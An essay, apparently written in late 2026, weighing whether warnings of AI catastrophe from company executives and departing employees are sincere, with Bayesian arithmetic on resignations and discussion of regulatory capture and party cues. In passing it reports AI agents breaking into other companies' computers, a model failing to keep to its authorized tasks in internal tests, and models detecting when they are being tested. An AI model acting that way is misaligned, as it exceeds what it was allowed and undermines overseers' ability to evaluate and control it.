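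The argument is weakest where it infers that a dangerous model is a useful one. A model that breaks into other companies' computers may be impressive, but few businesses want to give it their passwords. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, distrusts the executives as much as Serazio does but takes the opposite view of their customers. In a post on 13 September he wrote that the market "already punishes" models that behave unpredictably, so slowing down to make them reliable was "simply good business". If he is right, danger puts customers off, though it could still attract investors, who are betting on what the technology might become.

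Monday's losses are some evidence against the idea that warnings of doom raise share prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, and the losses fell on their suppliers and on SoftBank. Amodei had also proposed a slowdown, which would reduce demand for chips, so investors were reacting to more than a warning. Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic at the time.

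### Extinction as a distraction

Baker's other complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from "the concrete harms of AI today", such as biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the energy that AI uses. The argument assumes that the public and regulators have limited attention, so time they spend on extinction reduces the time they spend on these harms. On this argument, companies also have a motive to shift attention, because rules about present harms would cost them money now, while rules about superintelligence would cost them money later, if ever.

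Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in Zurich are better evidence against the argument, because apocalyptic warnings did not reduce people's concern about present harms. But the experiments tested individual readers, and legislatures have limited time. A parliament that passes only one AI bill and devotes it to superintelligence may not get round to dealing with stolen data.

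Amodei fits the theory badly in one respect. He has also predicted mass unemployment among office workers, which an executive trying to distract people from nearer harms would be unlikely to do. But his September essay opens with a list of risks (loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption) that includes none of Baker's four examples.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The most popular suspicion, especially among Republicans, is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies turn regulation to their own advantage. The argument runs like this:

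1. Testing, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so safety rules weigh more heavily on small companies.
2. Some rivals could not comply at any price. Developers of open models let anyone download and change them, and a law that requires a gatekeeper would make this impossible.
3. Governments know less about AI than the leading companies do, so those companies will have a large say in the rules.
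4. Legislators will pass such rules only if they and their voters are frightened.
5. The leading companies therefore gain by frightening them.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough both to encourage regulation and to control what it looks like. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, makes the point about open models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* applied the argument to countries, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

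Sacks has made this charge the longest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him saying in May 2025 that Amodei turned legitimate concerns into "the most sensationalist version" of them. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he said that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. In a post of 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that the companies want competition law suspended so that they can "form a cartel", and that METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff mean it isn't independent.

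Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 14 September that it felt "a little bit weird" to see AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he named no company and did not say what he thought they hoped to gain. He cast doubt on the companies' motives without giving an argument.

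The first three premises are plausible, and companies in other industries have profited from rules they helped to write. But the argument is about who benefits from regulation, and it would hold equally well if the danger were real, since a company can profit from a necessary law.

### Scott Alexander's replies

In October 2026 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all three stories "clearly false". He gave three reasons, which do not all address the same suspicion.

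He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median in Grace's larger 2023 survey was only 5%, so the exact share is uncertain, but many people without a commercial stake are worried. Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun run AI companies and dismiss the danger, so a stake in AI evidently doesn't in itself produce warnings.

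Warnings from people outside the companies, such as Bengio, are a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger to advertise, distract or shut out rivals. They are better evidence for the danger than for the sincerity of the executives, who might be repeating something true for selfish reasons. They also make the executives' testimony less necessary, except about unreleased models, because only people inside the companies know what those models do. Sacks acknowledged this when he wrote to Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

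Alexander also shows that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" and called for regulation. He had already invested in DeepMind, so Alexander is not quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at the time.

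These dates are strong evidence against the idea that the executives made up their fears to raise money or obtain favorable laws. They aren't evidence against Sacks's 2025 complaint that Amodei exaggerated legitimate concerns, since people can hold a belief for years and then repeat it more loudly once doing so benefits them. In the same 2015 text, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He presumably meant it, but critics of regulatory capture fear exactly that kind of rule, and he now runs one of the companies that would want to be classed as good.

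Alexander also replies that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September support him. The call for a slowdown cost the companies' partners billions in market value and brought demands to shut down AI development. It did not win over the White House, where Trump called the warnings a hoax. Years of warnings had not made the executives trusted either, since three quarters of young Americans in CNBC's August poll distrusted Amodei. In Engagious's dial tests, naming the executives did not convince conservatives.

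This counts most against the capture theory, because a company that wanted friendly rules would have done better to flatter the administration that writes them. The theory could still be true, since people do attempt bad plans and Anthropic itself bore little of Monday's cost. The distraction theory could also be true, because talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects even if nobody intended it to.

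The warnings can be good for business without anyone planning it. A few of the people who feared superintelligence in 2014 concluded that they should build it first, and some of them now run the leading companies. Their beliefs and interests align because people with other beliefs chose other careers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him setting the pace. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns cannot be reconciled with his self-interest, so the industry should not police itself.

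### Why they don't stop

Other critics argue that the executives can't believe their own warnings, because if they did, they would stop. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," Vance said on the *All-In* podcast. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports Sacks's view that it makes no sense for Amodei to run such a company if he thinks its technology will end humanity, and that he should explain how to make it safe or let someone else lead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

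Anthropic argues that others would build the technology anyway. The law and security website Lawfare quotes the company's description of its strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the related argument that a pause by a single company would only "change who the front-runner is".

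Competing AI companies face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if two companies race, 9% if only one slows down and 3% if both do. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead to reduce the risk by one point. If both slow down, the risk falls by seven points and neither falls behind the other. An executive who believes these numbers can race and still ask for both companies to slow down without contradicting himself.

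Sacks disputes that the companies are stuck. He told Altman and Amodei that they have a "duopoly" at the frontier, that they agree with each other, and that they should simply "go ahead". This is a fair challenge, because the dilemma depends on the companies being unable to make a deal. Amodei replied that some useful agreements would be legally difficult, though Altman apparently thinks the companies can do a lot without a change in the law. There are also other competitors, and Amodei told CBS News that the greatest obstacle was uncertainty over whether China would take part. Sacks himself applies the same reasoning to countries, saying of China that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead".

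A worse weakness of the answer that competitors would build AI anyway is that people have already used it to justify starting several new competitors. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI. Each founder could say that AI was coming anyway and would be safer in his hands, and each made the race harder to stop.

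Amodei also has an answer that doesn't depend on competitors. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone who expects benefits on that scale may accept a risk that horrifies other people. His position is therefore consistent, but it doesn't give him the right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

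### Acts that cost something

When listeners can't tell what an executive believes, they can look at what the executive gives up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for a little over two weeks. Anthropic also paused some training. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to seem the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

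The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that didn't believe in catastrophe would also want to find out how its agents had broken into somebody else's computers, since it would face lawsuits if they did it again. If a worried chief executive would order such a pause with probability 0.9 and an unworried one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, no higher than for a speech. A long pause with no accident behind it would be far stronger evidence, because an unworried executive would almost never order one.

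A company gives up more by holding back a finished product than by issuing a warning. In late September, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. That decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation, since companies often hold back products that don't work properly. Restraint can also look like greed. Vance complained that companies desperate to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models were "being denied access" to the tools they needed, though Anthropic might describe the restriction as caution.

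Support for binding law should be the clearest sign of sincerity, because a law would hold the company to its word after the publicity had faded. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September. Supporting a particular bill is a harder test than asking for rules in general, which commits a company to little. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic opposed it at first, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this waffling. Musk supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

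The episode is awkward for both sets of critics. A company that wanted regulation for its own sake would have welcomed SB 1047, and so would one that feared extinction above everything. The episode fits better with companies that want rules, but only ones they find tolerable. Amodei's September essay has a similar limit. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a proposal designed to require no sacrifice from its author can't show his sincerity the way a sacrifice would, however wise it may be.

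Admitting outside evaluators is more of a sacrifice, because they can see things a company would rather hide. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, a power METR lacks.

Amodei went further in a second essay that autumn. Its principles for legislation include compulsory testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A speed limit would restrict the fastest companies first, including Anthropic. Campaigning for a bill that contains one would be better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than either essay.

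### Warning the public while selling it shares

Anthropic filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing in early June, according to The Decoder. That month Amodei argued in an essay that public concern about AI was justified and that the industry's trouble went beyond public relations. In September he called for a slowdown. The next day, news came out that Anthropic had made a profit for a second consecutive quarter, on revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Investors expected the company to begin its listing within weeks.

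A stock market listing gives listeners another reason to adjust for a company head's self-interest. Those who think danger attracts buyers will give the warning less weight, while those who think it frightens buyers will give it more.

If Anthropic listed its shares in the United States, investors could also sue it over false or misleading claims in the documents it used to sell them. It would therefore have to describe the risk of losing control of its models in terms its lawyers could defend, alongside its claims about its prospects. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August that Anthropic expected to claim a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Readers could then compare what the company says about catastrophe when it could be sued with what its chief executive says in an essay.

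Karpf describes Amodei as very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman has been willing to delay, telling Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public and that OpenAI would not do so in 2026. But his remark became news on the day that AI shares fell around the world, and even a chief executive who believed none of the warnings would have had good reason to wait.

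## Employees who resign or speak out: from Daniel Kokotajlo to Jacob Coxon

Current and former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems attract less suspicion than chief executives do. They see new models before the public does, but they don't have to sell them. Their warnings often annoy their employers, and some employees have been ready to lose a lot of money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo took that risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

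### The agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign

Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, estimates that he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a LessWrong post's figure of more than 500 former employees bound by such agreements.

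Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that they don't have to tell anyone. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

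1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk.
2. To give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.
3. To let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. It disclosed nothing about any particular model, since the signatories wanted the freedom to make such disclosures.

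### What Coxon wrote and what he gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. At OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had no reputation for speaking up about safety, and a former colleague quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* remembered him as a "normal researcher". His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day.

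Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces most of what Coxon wrote. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted companies to agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

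Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call either company's safety work fake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. When he said neither company was acting responsibly, he was judging the race between them, and most of his other claims were forecasts.

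Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with researchers who cashed out their stock before leaving other companies, though Mills says only that their shares had presumably vested. The value of Coxon's shares isn't public, so his sacrifice is hard to compare with Kokotajlo's. But someone who merely disliked the job would have had a strong reason to stay two more months.

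Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. In November Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him whether this undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money. After people mocked him on social media, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organizations, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard. He did not name the organizations.

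The shares made him look like a hypocrite, but they also gave him a financial reason to keep quiet. A slowdown would probably make OpenAI less valuable, so as long as he intended to keep the money, he was arguing against his own interest. He told Reich he would give it away if he thought it would change anything. A listener can reasonably think less of him for this and still believe he is afraid.

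Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other supporters of rapid AI development saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation favoring the largest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who spread his posts. Some of their organizations have funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a serious danger. These ties may explain why the posts spread so quickly, but Coxon left before his shares had vested, and someone taking part in a plot could have waited.

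Security experts raised a more substantial objection. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. They accept the same facts as Coxon but disagree with him about the implications.

### Disclosing facts and stating beliefs

Supporters and critics have called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets. A whistleblower discloses facts that outsiders could not otherwise get, often with documents to prove them. If a leaked document is genuine, the leaker's motives matter little. Someone who resigns and only states a belief gives listeners nothing to check, so his motives, friends and next job all affect how much weight his warning deserves.

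Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement with OpenAI helped expose the document, which journalists could read and the company had to answer for. He also forecast that OpenAI would behave irresponsibly as it neared human-level AI. The agreement supports that forecast only indirectly, by showing how the company treated critics.

The one factual claim Coxon made that others could check was that people inside the companies privately believe AI could kill everyone. His colleagues confirmed it almost at once. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority (ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026)), though he was giving his impression, not survey results. These reactions make it harder to argue that talk of extinction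 is only a performance for customers and investors. They don't show that the employees are right, since people who work together can share a mistaken belief.

Insiders are worth listening to about the danger itself mainly because they have access to unreleased models, but that access counts for less if they can't describe what they have seen. Coxon told Mills that models detecting when they are being tested is "just a daily fact" of the work, but AI companies had already published findings of this kind. Other insiders may know more than they can say. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to identify employees who could have leaked information to the press. Listeners can't tell whether a vague warning comes from someone bound by confidentiality or someone with nothing specific to report.

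A grievance or a new venture also weakens testimony. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Two months later he published a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade, and he started an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI. Listeners can reasonably ask whether the dismissal affected his view of OpenAI and whether the fund benefits from his forecast. Kokotajlo now leads a group that writes scenarios of AI development, so warning about AI is part of his job too, but he refused to sign the agreement before that group existed. When a speaker stands to gain from a book or an organization, it helps to know whether the warning came first.

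### One resignation among 2,000 employees

In the earlier invented example of a costly signal, a given employee had a 0.5% chance of resigning if the danger was real and a 0.05% chance if it was not, so his resignation had a likelihood ratio of 10.

But the public doesn't choose an employee in advance and wait to see what he does. It hears about whoever resigns. Suppose that a company has 2,000 employees who decide independently, each with those probabilities. Then

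P(at least one resigns) = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰

If each of 2,000 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of resigning when the danger is real and a 0.05% chance when it is not, the chance that at least one resigns is 99.996% in the first case and about 63% in the second. The news that somebody has resigned is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise a 10% belief in the danger to about 15%. Learning the person's name and seeing his face don't restore the tenfold ratio between the individual chances, because the public would have learned those details about anyone who resigned.

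More resignations make a big difference:

| Protest resignations | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 99.996% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| At least 2 | 99.95% | 26% | 3.8 | 30% |
| At least 3 | 99.7% | 8% | 12 | 58% |
| At least 5 | 97% | 0.4% | about 270 | 97% |

The table assumes that the listener knows only the minimum number of resignations. If he knew that exactly one of the 2,000 employees had resigned, that would be strong evidence against the danger, with a ratio of about 0.001, because the company should lose about ten employees in protest if the danger is real and about one if it is not. An exact count of four or more would favor the danger. Nobody has a complete count, since some people leave over safety without saying so.

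The results also depend heavily on the invented probabilities. If both were ten times smaller, a protest resignation would be unlikely even at a dangerous company, and news of one would have a ratio of about 6.6. If the company hired so many worried people that 0.25% would resign without any real danger, the ratio for one resignation would be almost exactly 1.

Resignations are also not independent of one another. Coxon took note when members of OpenAI's safety team, including Kokotajlo, left the company. Joe Benton, Coxon's former teammate on the British mathematical olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and later wrote that "we may not survive this". As with Hinton and Bengio, warnings that share a cause are weaker evidence than independent ones, so the ratios in the lower rows of the table are too high for such resignations.

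Seniority adds weight partly because there are fewer senior people. If the same probabilities apply to each person, the chance that at least one of 100 senior safety researchers resigns is 39% if the danger is real and 4.9% if it is not, a ratio of about 8. This calculation works only if the listener would have paid special attention to that group beforehand, because anyone can make a resignation look significant by choosing a small enough category afterward. Coxon was fairly junior, and KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* describes him that way.

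An employee's stated reason for leaving matters most when it contains specific information. An Anthropic safety researcher left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His warning tells listeners little beyond his state of mind. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence, said in May 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised that team a fifth of its computing power, so his complaint was specific enough to check. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave critics a reason to question his motives but did not affect whether the complaint was true.

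### Warning without leaving

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests whether the company's methods for aligning AI with human intentions work, replied to Coxon publicly. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, an estimate the BBC later asked Hinton about. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low but feared a superintelligence that arose from AI improving itself.

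Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement, like Hinton's. His admission about the plan deserves more weight, because he can know whether Anthropic has a good one and outsiders can't easily find out. Companies also don't like to admit that they lack a good plan. Hubinger still has the access that Coxon gave up by leaving. But Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so Hubinger probably risked less by speaking than he would have under a more hostile chief executive.

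The statement *Pacing the Frontier* let many people share the risk of speaking out. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, its signatories in July 2026 included Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. KSL puts the total at nearly 1,400. They wrote that companies were under intense competitive pressure, and that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

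With so many signatures, readers don't have to judge from one resignation, and the senior names make it hard to call the signatories a disgruntled fringe. But an employee whose chief executive has signed the same statement isn't arguing against his employer, and the words "might need the option" commit nobody to anything. The statement is good evidence that the worry is widespread at these companies, but weak evidence of how worried any one signatory is.

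Paul Christiano gave his warning while joining a company rather than leaving one. He wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually. In September 2026, when he announced that he would join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and warned that most people could die, Semafor reports.

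Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would be made safe, which makes his change of mind sound larger than it was. In 2023 he had already published estimates of a 22% chance that AI would take over and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His main change seems to be that he expects the danger sooner. His warning is still notable, because people who expected gradual progress had a reason to resist the conclusion that danger was near. Taking a job to work on the problem is also consistent with thinking it urgent, although a critic could reply that the job gives him a reason to call it urgent.

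Coxon told Reich that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. An employee's decision to stay therefore does not necessarily mean they doubt the danger. Hubinger and Coxon hold similar beliefs but disagree about where someone with those beliefs should work.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what happens to people who report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, but none comes from an AI lab. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties who worked for a large organization, often as a mid-level employee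 or executive.

Beri and Baker give a range where they lacked information about some cases. The lower figure counts only the cases in which they could confirm the feature, and the upper figure also counts all the unclear ones.

| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organization they reported | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
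| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |

The figures for motives overlap because a person can have several. All of these whistleblowers successfully reported wrongdoing, yet at least a third had a grudge, so a grievance is a poor reason to dismiss a factual disclosure. The sample can't show how often people with grievances make false accusations, because it contains only successful cases. It also favors famous cases, which probably explains why so few whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker relied on more than the whistleblowers' own accounts to judge motives, but people have an incentive to present themselves as principled, so the 87% may be too high.

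One of the 30, David Lochridge, worked for OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible. In 2018 he reported that the company had not properly tested the hull, and OceanGate fired him. The submersible imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. Lochridge, like Coxon, warned of a disaster that hadn't happened yet. But Lochridge could point to a particular hull and to tests that engineers knew how to do, while Coxon has no comparable defect to point to because the systems he fears don't exist.

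### Effects on law and inside the companies

The clearest legal effects have come from insiders who disclosed documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal files in 2021 showing that the company knew its products caused harm. AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. She may have strengthened them, but the European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, before she went public.

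AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's SB-53, the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but later in the same article it calls the direct link unknown. Both measures address problems that he helped make public, and the timing fits, but there is no further evidence of a link. His influence on OpenAI is easier to establish, because the company changed its agreements within days of the press reports.

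Coxon's resignation has not led to any new law so far, but politicians used it to promote measures they already supported. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, renewed their call for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, urged Congress to pass a bill she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte to tighten oversight of advanced models.

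Coxon may have had more effect inside the companies. A *New York Times* report carried by the *Irish Times*, based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google meeting to discuss how to raise awareness. Six of those interviewed said that some employees were now urging executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. Employees had been holding such meetings since the Hugging Face attack in July, so Coxon's resignation probably encouraged an existing movement. He told Reich that the companies pay lip service to slowing down so that their employees don't leave in large numbers.

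### Why polls can't isolate Coxon's effect

Polls can't show how much the resignation changed public opinion, because too much else happened at the same time. On the Sunday before it, Pachocki had published a warning that nobody was prepared for rapid growth in machine intelligence. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* points out that on the day of the resignation, OpenAI claimed an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Hubinger's reply and Hinton's BBC interview came the next day, and Amodei's essay three days after that. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 20 September, after all of these.

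Even a daily poll would struggle to isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation. With 1,000 new respondents a day, it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 6 percentage points from one day to the next, and pollsters would have roughly a day to measure it before the other warnings arrived. Some of those warnings were also reactions to Coxon. Hubinger was replying to him directly, so it is unclear whether people persuaded by Hubinger should count toward the resignation's effect.

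Researchers could use Coxon's post to run the missing experiment on messengers for a narrower question, whether his sacrifice made the warning more convincing. They could tell some readers only that he was a former Anthropic researcher, and tell others also that he had left two months before his shares vested. Because the original post has more than 115 million views, it might be hard to find Americans who follow AI news and have not already seen it.

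## Donald Trump's "hoax" posts and the pull of party

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as false in a series of Truth Social posts. He called them part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia then took a call from Trump during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over".

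A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands, which voters may use instead of weighing the arguments. This can be a sensible shortcut on taxes, because a leader who shares a voter's values will probably favor the policies the voter would choose after studying them. It is a poorer guide to whether people could lose control of an AI system, because that is mostly a question of fact, and sharing a voter's values doesn't help a leader answer it.

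### Mixed messages from Republicans

David Sacks had made similar claims before Trump did. According to Basu, Sacks had attributed alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season. Vice President Vance made his "Trojan horse" remark on the same day as Trump's posts but left open whether the danger was real.

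On 19 September Trump extended the charge to opponents of data centers. He wrote that the campaign against AI was a hoax by "Radical Left Dumocrats" and had begun with an attack on data centers. In the same post he promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). Late that month he and leading figures from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. A Republican who wanted to follow the president could have concluded either that AI needed no guardrails or that Trump had just introduced some.

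Other Republicans contradicted him. Senator Kennedy was pushing his kill switch bill in the same weeks. Texas governor Greg Abbott said that data center companies had dug their own grave, which Stan calls an unusually direct break with a president of his own party. Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

### Party cues in experiments

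For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope surveyed about 1,300 Americans in January 2017 on ten subjects, such as the minimum wage. Some respondents read only the policy, while others also read that Trump supported it. Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on these subjects, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him.

Republicans moved towards whichever position was attributed to Trump. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives. The conservatives who followed him to a liberal position are the most telling case, because their principles should have held them back.

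A leader can also move the other party in the opposite direction. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson described survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election in which people learned that John McCain or Barack Obama backed a policy. The endorsements turned the opposing party against the policy but did not persuade the candidate's own party. Barber and Pope found that Republicans did follow Trump, so his influence over his party may be unusual. If both results apply to AI, the "hoax" posts should have made Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried.

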